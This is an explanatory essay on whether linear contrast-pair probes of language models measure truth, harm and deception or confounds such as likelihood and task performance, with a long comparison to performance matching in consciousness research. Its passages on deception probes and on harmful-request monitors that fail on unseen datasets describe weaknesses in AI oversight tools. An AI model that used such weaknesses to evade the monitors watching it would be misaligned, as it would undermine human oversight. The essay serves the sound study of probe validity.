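# Do contrast-pair probes of language models measure truth, harm and deception, or task performance?

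## What is a contrast-pair probe, and what is a confound in one?

A contrast-pair probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether it is true, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Researchers train it on pairs of inputs built to differ only in that property. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" have the same grammar and name the same city, but only the first is true. A probe trained on enough such pairs separates new true sentences from false ones almost perfectly, so it seems natural to call it a truth probe.

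But the first sentence is also much more likely to appear in text, because "France" often follows "Paris is in" in written English. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the truth of their statements about cities correlated at r = .85 with the log-probability that the model LLaMA-2-70B gave them. A probe that detected only likelihood would get most of these statements right. Likelihood is a confound here, meaning a variable that differs along with the property the probe is named for (the target property), so that the probe can use it instead. Probes named for harmfulness and deception may also be detecting a confound.

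The question matters in practice because companies now run probes on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect when users ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. This work informed probes now running in the public product. Probes are cheap to run because they use numbers the model has already computed. The best ones roughly matched a second language model acting as judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Anthropic wants such monitors because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and a monitor that sees only the text may miss it (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

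### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) does further processing. Neither replaces the vector; both add to it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update as

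$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t),$$

where $h_t^{l}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no activation can reflect a whole sentence before the sentence ends. Many probes therefore read the last token. To test that choice, Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt ending in the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, then copied its activations, one position and layer at a time, into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. The copies that shifted the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE" were at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full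 stop, and where the model was about to give its verdict.

A linear probe multiplies the activation $x$ by a vector of weights $\theta$ and adds a constant, giving the score $\theta^\top x + b$. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along it the activation lies.

### Four ways to find the direction

The simplest recipe needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

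$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

Logistic regression instead treats $\sigma(\theta^\top x + b)$ as the probability that a statement is true, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. Marks and Tegmark point out that if the activations also vary with a second feature that is unrelated to the labels, but whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts $\theta$ away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. This improves classification, but $\theta$ no longer matches the truth direction. The difference of means avoids this error but is still affected by confounds. If true statements are more likely on average than false ones, their mean activation also shifts along the likelihood direction.

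The method in *Representation Engineering* (2023) can work without labels. It subtracts one member of each pair from the other and runs principal component analysis on the differences to find the direction along which they vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, put a piece of logic in the place of labels. Their contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", attaches "Yes" to make $x^{+}$ and "No" to make $x^{-}$, and looks for a probe $p$ whose two outputs behave as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two terms:

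$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p(x^{+}) - (1 - p(x^{-}))\,\right]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p(x^{+}),\, p(x^{-})\,\}^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this, so the loss also includes a confidence term, which is 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. Confidence here means the probe's confidence, not the model's, which is defined below. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", and Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling scored better in their tests. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for answers taken from the models' output probabilities after a correction for bias towards one answer.

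What a CCS probe finds depends mostly on the contrast pairs, and little on the logical consistency its loss requires. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the loss separately, using a symmetric version of the confidence term. On statements about cities, with Llama-2-7B, the full loss gave 99% accuracy, the confidence term alone gave 98%, and the consistency term alone gave 70%. They explain that extreme probabilities require activations to lie far out along the probe's direction, so the confidence term favours directions in which the activations vary a lot. In contrast-pair data, such a direction is often whatever the pairs contrast. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss equally well. They also cite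 an estimate that principal components of the pair differences do 97 to 98% as well as CCS.

### What the pairing cancels

Schouten and Bloem describe an ideal pair as one in which the two activations differ only by a step along the target direction $t$, that is, $x_i^{+} = x_i^{-} + \alpha_i t$. Topic, grammar and length belong to what the two members share, and subtraction removes them. Now suppose that likelihood also changes with the label, along a direction $\ell$. The difference becomes

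$$x_i^{+} - x_i^{-} = \alpha_i t + \beta_i \ell,$$

and the average over all pairs is $\bar{\alpha}\, t + \bar{\beta}\, \ell$, a mixture of truth and likelihood. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help. It gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture. The likelihood part drops out only if the likelihood gap favours the true member in some pairs and the false member in others, to about the same extent. Real activations need not add up this neatly, but the rule carries over well enough: pairing removes what the two members share and keeps whatever changes with the label. How much they share depends on the kind of pair.

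A fixed template keeps the grammar the same across true and false statements, and using each city once with the right country and once with a wrong one balances the cities too. The true and false statements still differ in likelihood and in how strongly the two names are associated. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used easy statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", to separate what a model represents from what it can work out. This also holds difficulty nearly constant, so the probe's training data includes no statements that are hard for the model.

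The two versions of a question in a contrast pair differ only in the last word, "Yes" or "No". To remove that word's effect, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from each "No" version. The remaining difference reflects both which answer is correct and which answer the model assigns the higher probability. These are the same answer whenever the model gets the question right. Burns and colleagues tried to separate the two by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions, which were meant to make the models answer wrongly too. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9% while the accuracy of the CCS probe held steady, which suggests that the probe was not just copying the output. However, the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so for them the test could do little to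 distinguish the correct answer from the model's preferred one.

Pairs built from honest and dishonest instructions can be matched much more closely. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then insert the same factual sentence as the model's reply to both prompts. They train the probe only on the reply, without its last five tokens, so the training text includes "The blue whale is the" but not the end of the sentence. Because the replies are identical, the probe can't separate the pair by their wording, but it can still use anything the instruction changes. That includes the persona the model has adopted and perhaps how predictable the reply is, since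 a plain fact seems less expected from someone told to deceive.

Harmful and harmless requests are usually the most loosely matched, and often aren't paired at all. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes its direction as the difference between the mean activation of 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench and that of 450 harmless prompts from Alpaca. The two sets share a chat format and a system prompt, but they differ in subject, phrasing, length and their writers' habits as well as in harmfulness. Wang and colleagues create a closer match by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", although they use such rewrites to test probes, not to train them.

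### Difficulty, confidence and likelihood

Likelihood is one of several performance confounds, variables that reflect how well or how easily the model handles an input. These variables are correlated in ordinary data. For example, a model assigns high probability to text stating a familiar fact, and it tends to answer questions about that fact confidently and correctly. They are still different quantities, and each is measured separately.

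Task performance is how well the model does what the task requires; on a set of questions, it is the share answered correctly. Difficulty belongs to the item. To measure it, put the same question to the model many times with random sampling, or to several models once, and count how often the answer is wrong. Confidence belongs to an answer. It is the degree to which the model's output probability concentrates on that answer (0.97 on "Paris" is high, 0.4 with the rest spread over other cities is low), or else a figure the model states in words, and the two versions need not agree. Likelihood, or fluency, belongs to a text, whoever wrote it. The usual measure is the mean log-probability per token,

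$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. The averaging keeps long texts from scoring low merely because they are long.

When a model makes a confident error, its confidence is high but its performance is poor. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, is a good place to look for such errors. In *Representation Engineering*, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat got 29.9% of its items right under the standard scoring, which counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. On most items, therefore, the model gave some false option a higher probability than the true one. (A false option can rank above the true one without high confidence, but a misconception that the training text repeats often enough will produce both.) A truthfulness direction taken from the same model's activations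 picked the right option up to 69.8% of the time. Such errors also show that confidence differs from difficulty, because a question that the model gets wrong on every attempt counts as hard even if the model is confident in its answer.

Correctness, difficulty, text likelihood and model confidence can vary separately. If a model solves a multiplication problem once in ten attempts, the problem has a difficulty of 0.9. A probe that tracks correctness should score the one correct attempt higher than the nine failures, while a probe that tracks difficulty should score all ten alike. The same problem is still hard when written in fluent English, whereas "22 + 59 = 237" is improbable text but easy to reject. A question full of typing errors is also unlikely text, though the model may be nearly certain of the answer.

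A language model can also assign high probability to a false statement. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Adding "not" reverses which statements are true but does not fully reverse which words are probable. Across Marks and Tegmark's negated city statements, truth and log-probability correlate at −.63.

Such cases take effort to construct, possibly because of how models learn to separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, it came to separate true from false along a line, because representing which kind of text it was processing reduced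 its error in predicting the next tokens. If large models acquire a truth direction in the same way, they do so because truth helps to predict text, and truth and text prediction would probably be hard to tell apart in ordinary prose.

### What a high score can show

The usual measure of a probe's performance is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require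 a threshold above which the probe flags a case. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer it to accuracy for this reason, because different kinds of probe put their scores on different scales.

Researchers commonly train a probe on about 80% of a dataset and test it on the rest. This can show that a probe has memorised its training examples, but it cannot reveal a confound, because the held-out items come from the same source and have the same correlation. If every true statement in the source is more likely than every false one, a perfect likelihood probe and a perfect truth probe will both score 1.0 on any sample from it.

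Results from Natarajan and colleagues suggest that such scores are easy to get. For each of ten deception datasets, they trained a probe on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Scores that high show that something separates honest from deceptive replies in each of those nine datasets, but not what it is. Their default instruction-pair probe, trained on none of the ten, scored 0.374 on one of them, which means it gave honest replies higher deception scores than deceptive ones more often than not.

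The drop looks even steeper for harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out data from the training source, but one of them, on Gemma-3-27B, recognised 0.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a dataset it had not seen. That figure probably overstates the failure, because accuracy depends on a threshold. If all the scores shift down on new data, every harmful request can fall below the threshold while still ranking above the harmless ones. The loss is smaller when measured by AUROC, which measures ranking. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites a gap of 8 to 16 points between tests on the same sources and tests on left-out datasets.

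A probe may also succeed on a new dataset because the new data has the same confound. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about Spanish vocabulary, for example, truth and log-probability correlate at .95. A probe that tracked only log-probability could be trained on the statements about cities and lose little accuracy on the Spanish ones. It would do worse than chance on the negated statements, where the correlation is negative.

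## Why do consciousness researchers match task performance?

Consciousness researchers have an older version of this problem. They want to know what happens in the brain when a person consciously sees something rather than processing it without awareness. Their standard tool, the contrastive method, is also a subtraction. They show a person a faint shape many times, ask each time whether the person saw it, and subtract the average brain activity on the "no" trials from the average on the "yes" trials. If the two sets of trials differ only in awareness, the difference should be the activity that supports awareness.

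In practice the trials also differ in performance. A person who is aware of a shape is usually better at telling what it was, where it was and whether it was there at all. The subtraction may therefore isolate the activity behind good perception, some of which might occur without awareness. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco argue in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds* that researchers should instead use performance matching, which compares conditions in which people do the task equally well but report different degrees of awareness. Matching also helps control for factors that nobody can measure directly, such as effort and memory load, because these are probably similar when people do equally well.

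### Performance without awareness

Matching makes sense only if awareness and performance can vary separately, and the main evidence that they can is blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When asked to guess what is there, they do much better than chance, and some are right more than 80% of the time while believing they are only guessing. Conversely, a person who hallucinates can have a vivid experience when there is nothing to discriminate. For these reasons, Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco reject the proposal to count people as aware whenever they discriminate above chance, which would mean disregarding what the patients say about their own experience.

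Blindsight also allows a matched comparison within one person. Persaud and colleagues showed a patient faint stimuli on the sighted side and strong ones on the blind side, adjusting them until the patient did equally well on both. Frontal and parietal areas were still more active for stimuli on the sighted side. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015) point out in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* that few laboratories can repeat this because it depends on a single rare patient.

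The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that people with blindsight have severely degraded conscious vision in the affected area, rather than perception without any awareness, as is usually thought. They might deny seeing because the experience is too faint and strange for them to call it sight. Even if he is right, blindsight could still be a case of equal performance with unequal awareness, which is all that performance matching requires.

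Healthy people don't seem to show blindsight in its full form. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which Peters and Lau flashed a tilted pattern in one of two intervals and nothing in the other. People guessed the tilt for both intervals and then bet on the guess they trusted more. If they could perceive the tilt without awareness, they should have guessed the tilt of some faint patterns above chance without being able to tell which guess to back. Peters and Lau found no such patterns. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* reports a similar failure to find blindsight with faces. It distinguishes absolute blindsight, in which awareness disappears, from relative blindsight, in which performance is equal and only the degree of awareness or confidence differs. Most work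 on healthy people has relied on relative blindsight.

### Two mask delays

The best-known example is an experiment by Lau and Passingham (2006), excerpted in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness*. They flashed a target, either a white square or a diamond, on a black screen and followed it with a mask, a larger figure that fits closely around the target's outline. The mask makes the target harder to identify. As the delay between the two grows, accuracy first falls and then recovers, so people do equally well at certain pairs of delays, one short and one long.

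On every trial, people said whether the shape was a square or a diamond, and whether they had seen it or guessed. They identified the shape about equally often at delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds, but were more likely to say they had guessed at 33 milliseconds. According to Morales, Chiang and Lau, the share of trials on which people claimed to have seen the shape differed by only about 10% between the two delays.

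Lau and Passingham then scanned people's brains during the task and compared all the long-delay trials with all the short-delay ones. Only the middle part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, was more active at the long delay. Parietal areas, further back, showed no significant difference even under lenient statistical thresholds. But when the researchers compared correct with incorrect trials, whatever the delay, they found differences across the ventral prefrontal, premotor, parietal and temporal cortices. That wide pattern resembles the one earlier studies had reported for consciousness. Lau and Passingham suggested that some of the parietal activity in those studies reflected performance, since in most experiments people who are more aware also perform better.

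Critics have questioned whether the task was the same at both delays. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, first repeated the experiment with 30 students and got the same pattern: equal accuracy at 35 and 105 milliseconds, and significantly fewer "seen" reports at 35. They then argued that the eye fuses target and mask into one image at the short delay. Four small black triangles, the parts of the background that neither figure covers, remain visible in that image, and people can work out the shape from their arrangement. At the long delay, people see the shape itself. These two cues might allow equal accuracy even if one feels much more like seeing. They also tested a task with a single cue, in which people had to find the side of a pattern that was missing a dot. In that task, pairs of delays with equal accuracy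 also had equal rates of "seen" reports.

Peters, Ro and Lau, in *Who's afraid of response bias?* (2016), answer that Maniscalco and Lau later reproduced the effect with stimuli for which the cues were better matched. They also respond to Balsdon and Azzopardi, who found in *Absolute and relative blindsight* (2015) that the effect vanished when they measured performance with a task designed to remove any preference for one answer. A preference for answering "square" would matter only if it were stronger at one delay than at the other, which Peters and colleagues think unlikely, and the replications found the effect using d′, a measure of sensitivity that such a preference does not distort. Peters and colleagues concede that the original experiment did not monitor stimulus timing carefully, that the effect is small though replicable, and that Lau's laboratory now uses other designs. The behavioural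 effect is therefore probably real, but the claim about the prefrontal cortex depends on a 10% difference in reports and needs other evidence.

### How accuracy can stay equal while confidence changes

It may seem odd that two conditions could be equally hard and yet feel different. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of such judgements, shows how this can happen. On each trial the stimulus produces some amount of internal evidence, a single number $e$, which varies from trial to trial because perception is noisy. Suppose that diamonds tend to produce negative values and squares positive ones. The person answers "square" if $e$ is above zero and "diamond" otherwise. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in units of their standard deviation:

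$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{square}} - \mu_{\text{diamond}}}{\sigma}.$$

Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco give an example with two conditions. In condition A, the average values of the evidence are −1 and +1, and the standard deviation is 1. In condition B, the averages are −2 and +2, and the standard deviation is 2. In both conditions, the person reports high confidence whenever the evidence is below −2 or above +2.

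| | Averages | Standard deviation | d′ | Correct | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | −1 and +1 | 1 | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Condition B | −2 and +2 | 2 | 2 | 84% | 52% |

The figures can be checked using trials with a square, where the average evidence is one standard deviation above zero in both conditions. The evidence therefore falls on the correct side 84% of the time. In condition A, the confidence threshold of +2 is another standard deviation above the average, so only 16% of trials exceed it. In condition B, the average is +2, so half of the trials exceed the threshold. Another 2% fall below −2, where the person is confident and wrong. Confidence differs between the conditions because it depends on the absolute amount of evidence. Accuracy is the same because it depends on the ratio of signal to noise, which doesn't change.

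The example assumes that the confidence thresholds stay fixed. If the person moved them to −4 and +4 in condition B, high confidence would drop back to 16%. People are bad at changing their thresholds from one trial to the next, so experimenters often mix the two conditions at random.

Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau built stimuli on this principle. They showed clouds of dots in which some fraction drifted left or right and the rest moved at random. When they added dots but kept the fraction fixed, accuracy stayed the same and confidence rose. Samaha and colleagues got the same result by raising the contrast of a striped pattern and the noise around it in proportion.

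These experiments measured confidence, which is not quite the same as awareness, because a person can be sure of an answer for reasons other than a clear view. But the two are usually correlated, and Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco accept confidence as an indirect measure of awareness because people find confidence easier to rate than the quality of their experience. The model also may not explain the masking experiment. In *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness*, Maniscalco and Lau (2016) compared several models of how accuracy and reported visibility diverge. The best fit came from hierarchical models, in which a later stage evaluates the output of early perception and produces the report.

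### Why correct trials are not enough

It seems much easier to match performance by running an ordinary experiment, discarding every trial with a wrong answer, and comparing the aware and unaware trials that remain. Accuracy is then 100% in both groups.

Accuracy on the selected trials is 100% because the experimenter kept only correct answers, and a correct answer can come from a guess. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a person perceives the stimulus on 20% of trials and guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses are right, so the person is correct on 20% + 40% = 60% of trials, and two thirds of those correct answers are guesses. Someone who perceives the stimulus on 90% of trials is correct 95% of the time, and only about 5% of the correct answers are guesses. If people perform like the first person without awareness and like the second with it, comparing correct trials mostly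 compares lucky guesses with answers based on perception.

Lamy, Salti and Bar-Haim tried to fix the method by mathematically removing the effect of lucky guesses. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people located a small patch of tilted lines in one of four quadrants and then said whether they had been aware of it. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so the researchers could use accuracy on the unaware trials to estimate how many correct answers were lucky. They assumed that brain activity is the same for a lucky guess as for a wrong answer, and subtracted the lucky guesses' share from the activity on correct unaware trials. A large, widespread difference between aware and unaware trials remained, which they interpreted as a signature of consciousness.

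Morales, Chiang and Lau object that this treats perception as all or nothing, as if a wrong answer meant that the brain had not processed the target at all. Signal detection theory instead treats evidence as a matter of degree. In condition A above, if high confidence stands for awareness, the evidence on trials with a square averages about 2.5 when the person is correct and aware, 1 when correct and unaware, and about −0.5 when wrong and unaware. The first two groups of trials are both 100% correct, but the evidence is two and a half times as strong when the person is aware. The average on the wrong trials is not zero, so subtracting them does not remove the effect of weaker processing.

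The data from Lamy and colleagues contain further evidence against the all-or-nothing view. If people become aware of a target only after processing it successfully, they should almost never be aware of it but wrong about its location. This happened on 11% of trials at short exposures and 3.9% at long ones, whereas blinks, sneezes and slips of the finger usually cause errors on at most 1% of trials.

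Morales, Chiang and Lau simulated 10,000 trials of a two-choice task to measure how far the correction falls short. The simulated brain response grew with the evidence, and aware trials also had a late wave that represented awareness. A perfect correction would leave only the late wave, but the guess correction also left much of the earlier activity, so the result was almost the same as with no correction. They got much closer by first enlarging the unaware response to make up proportionally for its weaker evidence, then subtracting it. This worked because they had made the simulated response proportional to the evidence, which real brain activity may not be. They conclude that matching performance across conditions is still the best method available.

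### What a valid comparison requires

Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco reduce the logic of performance matching to three requirements:

- Researchers have some reason to think that a certain kind of processing can occur without awareness, so that it needs controlling.
- They show that this processing is equal across the conditions, by finding equal performance on a task that depends on it.
- Awareness still differs between the conditions.

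Equal performance on one task is weaker evidence of equal processing than it looks. While a person judges whether a pattern tilts left or right, the visual system also detects that something is there, recognises it as a pattern of stripes and estimates how far it tilts. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco call the measured task the probed task, and call the others, which the experiment could have measured, latent tasks. Performance on latent tasks can differ even when performance on the probed task is identical.

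Conditions A and B, for example, are equal for telling squares from diamonds, but shapes are easier to detect in condition B. Suppose some trials have no shape, and the evidence on them has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the person reports a shape whenever the evidence is below −2 or above +2, they will wrongly report one on about 5% of these blank trials in either condition. When there is a shape, they will report it on 16% of trials in condition A and 52% in condition B. Greater activity in a brain area in condition B might therefore reflect easier detection, even though the experimenter had matched performance on the only task people were given.

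*Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* (2025) reports a difference of this kind in the brain. Thirty people looked for an illusory triangle in a rapid stream of images. In one condition, a mask made the triangle hard to see. In the other, the triangle came so soon after an earlier target that people often missed it, an effect called the attentional blink. The researchers adjusted the mask's contrast until accuracy was the same in both conditions. The failures still had different causes, because masking disrupted the later stage of visual processing, which joins separate elements into a triangle, while the attentional blink spared it.

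No experiment can test every latent task, so in practice researchers match performance on a representative one and assume that performance on the rest is close, since better vision usually improves all of them together. That assumption is weakest when the experimenter has changed the stimulus, as Koizumi and colleagues did by adding dots.

### Does matching remove part of awareness?

Some theories of consciousness imply that matching performance removes part of what the experiment is meant to find. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it available for speech, memory and planning. Broadcasting also improves how the brain processes that information. On this view, better discrimination is partly an effect of consciousness, so equalising discrimination removes some of that effect. Higher-order theorists don't share this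 concern. They hold that awareness depends on a later process that monitors perception, so they expect awareness to vary even when performance is matched.

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, raises this objection against Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau. Both hold that researchers must control for signal strength (Lau calls it performance capacity), meaning how easily the perceiver can discriminate a stimulus. Both also accept that some controls are absurd. For example, a study of whether height helps in basketball should not compare people whose bones are the same length, because tall people just are people with long bones. But they argue that signal strength and consciousness can't be related as bone length and height are, because blindsight shows that one can occur without the other.

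Schwitzgebel replies that height can also vary while bone length stays the same. People are one or two centimetres taller in the morning than at night because the tissue between the bones of the spine compresses during the day. A researcher could therefore study the effect of height with bone length held constant by comparing the same players in the morning and at night, but this would discard nearly all the variation in height and add time of day as a confound. So the fact that two things can vary separately does not show that one is a confound in the study of the other, because it may be a component. Whether signal strength is a component of consciousness depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and Schwitzgebel concludes that it would be circular to use performance matching as evidence against global workspace theory.

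Michel and Lau both replied in the comments below the post. Michel says his main demand is modest. Nobody would study unconscious vision by asking people to shut their eyes, because that would compare conscious vision with no vision. He thinks many experiments come close to this, since heavy masking degrades the signal so early that little is left for unconscious processing. He also points out that consciousness and performance can separate widely, from very weak performance with consciousness to very strong performance without it. Defenders of the global workspace have to allow for some unconscious discrimination. They can say that the workspace boosts discrimination, but any difference in signal that arises before the information reaches the workspace is still a confound.

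Lau replies that consciousness researchers want a general theory, one that applies to animals and perhaps to machines, so they have to separate what constitutes consciousness from what usually accompanies it in people. Similarly, bone length may be a fair stand-in for height in a study of adult humans, but it wouldn't work in a general theory of height that has to cover jellyfish, because jellyfish have no bones.

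Michel's modest demand is hard to dispute, and Schwitzgebel says he agrees with almost all of it. Exact matching is harder to defend. If awareness improves discrimination, which then improves memory, holding discrimination constant would hide a real effect of awareness on memory, just as holding occupation constant hides part of the effect of education on income. Schwitzgebel also suggests that blindsight patients may discriminate by an unusual route, and so may reveal little about how awareness and discrimination are related in everyone else.

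The dispute matters much more for negative results than for positive ones. If a difference in brain activity remains when performance is equal, better performance on that task cannot explain it, whichever theory is true. If the difference disappears, it may have reflected either performance or the part of awareness that improves performance. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco make the related point that equal performance in two conditions does not show that awareness plays no part in the task. In Lau and Passingham's experiment, the prefrontal difference is therefore better evidence than the lack of a parietal one. A global workspace theorist can accept the whole result and say that matching performance removed the parietal contribution.

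### What does "seen" mean?

Matching equalises performance, but researchers still rely on people's reports to establish that awareness differs. A person says "seen" when an experience meets their own standard for what counts as seeing. This standard, called the criterion, can change while the experience stays the same. For example, someone who loses money for every false alarm will say "seen" less often. A small change in wording can also shift the criterion. In Jannati and Di Lollo's missing-dot task, people said "seen" considerably more often when asked whether they "think" they saw the target than when asked whether they "actually" saw it, although their accuracy didn't change.

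Fahrenfort and colleagues (2025), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, show that shifting the criterion also changes the brain data if researchers sort trials by report, as the contrastive method usually does. Suppose a stimulus produces evidence with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A liberal observer says "seen" when the evidence is above 1.5, and a conservative observer only when it is above 2.5. The liberal observer's "seen" trials average about 2.5 and the "unseen" ones 0.9. For the conservative observer, the averages are 3.1 and 1.5. Both averages are higher because the trials between 1.5 and 2.5, which are the liberal observer's weakest "seen" trials, are the conservative observer's strongest "unseen" ones. The conservative observer therefore seems to have stronger conscious and unconscious processing, even though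 both observers perceive the stimulus equally well.

Fahrenfort and colleagues tested this in two experiments with brain recordings. People watched a rapid stream of textures, some of which contained a square. They lost small amounts of money for missing a square in the liberal condition, and for reporting one that wasn't there in the conservative condition. The penalties changed the criterion a lot and sensitivity (d′) only a little. In the first experiment, with 16 people, the criterion rose from −0.30 in the liberal condition to 0.73 in the conservative one, and d′ from 2.12 to 2.39. The researchers then measured how well a classifier could tell from the recordings whether a square had been present. When they sorted the trials by report, the classifier did better in the conservative condition. Without sorting, its performance did not differ significantly between the conditions.

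The 26 people in the second experiment used the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from 0 for no experience to 3 for a clear one. Many researchers use it hoping that people will choose 0 only on trials where they saw nothing. The penalties shifted people's use of every level of the scale, even though their instructions were to report only what they experienced. Two of the scale's proponents, Sandberg and Overgaard, objected that the instructions and the penalties departed from normal practice. Fahrenfort and colleagues replied that every experiment sets a criterion somehow, even if only through the share of trials that contain a target.

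Performance matching avoids part of this problem. Lau and Passingham compared all trials at one delay with all trials at the other, so the criterion didn't affect which trials they compared. It may still have affected the reports. If the longer delay only made people more willing to say "seen", the prefrontal activity could reflect that willingness.

Peters and colleagues think critics make too much of the criterion. Balsdon and Azzopardi had asked for confidence ratings from 1 to 4 and found that the difference between mask delays disappeared if they counted every rating above 1 as "seen". In reply, Peters and colleagues imagine counting overweight people in the United States and Hong Kong. The two places differ if the cut-off is 200 pounds. With an absurd cut-off, such as 50 pounds or 600 pounds, nearly everyone or nearly no one is overweight in both places, but this doesn't show that the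 populations weigh the same. The analogy is a good answer to the claim that an effect is unreal because it depends on the cut-off. It doesn't address the possibility that people apply different cut-offs in the two conditions, which researchers usually guard against by mixing the conditions at random.

Peters and Lau tried to do without a criterion by asking healthy people to bet on whichever of two guesses they trusted more. Fahrenfort and colleagues doubt that this task still measures experience, because choosing which interval to bet on looks much like an ordinary test of which interval contained the target.

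People's starting level of awareness also matters. On the Perceptual Awareness Scale, going from 0 to 1 means starting to experience something, while going from 2 to 3 means seeing something already visible more clearly. Performance-matched experiments have mostly compared intermediate levels of awareness, so they reveal more about clarity than about the difference between being conscious and not. The narrow range also makes null results hard to interpret. Koizumi and colleagues used performance-matched stimuli to test whether confidence improves mental control, such as deciding whether to respond or hold back, and found no benefit. But average confidence rose only from about 2 to 2.3, or from 2.3 to 2.5, on a scale of 1 to 4, so a benefit that appears only at much lower or higher confidence would not have shown up.

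### Triangulation

Matching can't produce two conditions that differ only in awareness, because something has to cause that difference, and the cause is a confound, whether it is the stimulus, the person's attention or a magnetic pulse to the brain. For example, more dots make a stronger stimulus. Another of Koizumi and colleagues' methods overlays a stronger and a weaker striped pattern that tilt opposite ways, and asks for the tilt of the stronger. Raising the contrast of both can increase confidence without changing accuracy, because people judge their confidence mainly by the evidence for the answer they chose and give little weight to the evidence against it. The experimenter can keep the total contrast equal across conditions by reducing the background noise, but then the noise differs, and the weaker pattern may still prompt the wrong response.

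Older designs have the opposite weakness. An experimenter can show exactly the same stimulus on every trial and make it so faint that people notice it only some of the time. The stimulus is therefore not a confound, but performance differs greatly between trials where people see it and trials where they don't.

Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco therefore propose triangulation, which means running several designs whose confounds do not overlap and keeping only the brain activity that accompanies awareness in all of them. Matching performance should remove activity that reflects performance, and keeping the stimulus identical should remove activity that reflects the stimulus. They acknowledge that awareness may interact differently with each confound, so the activity related to awareness may differ between designs. Keeping only the overlap would then discard some of that activity.

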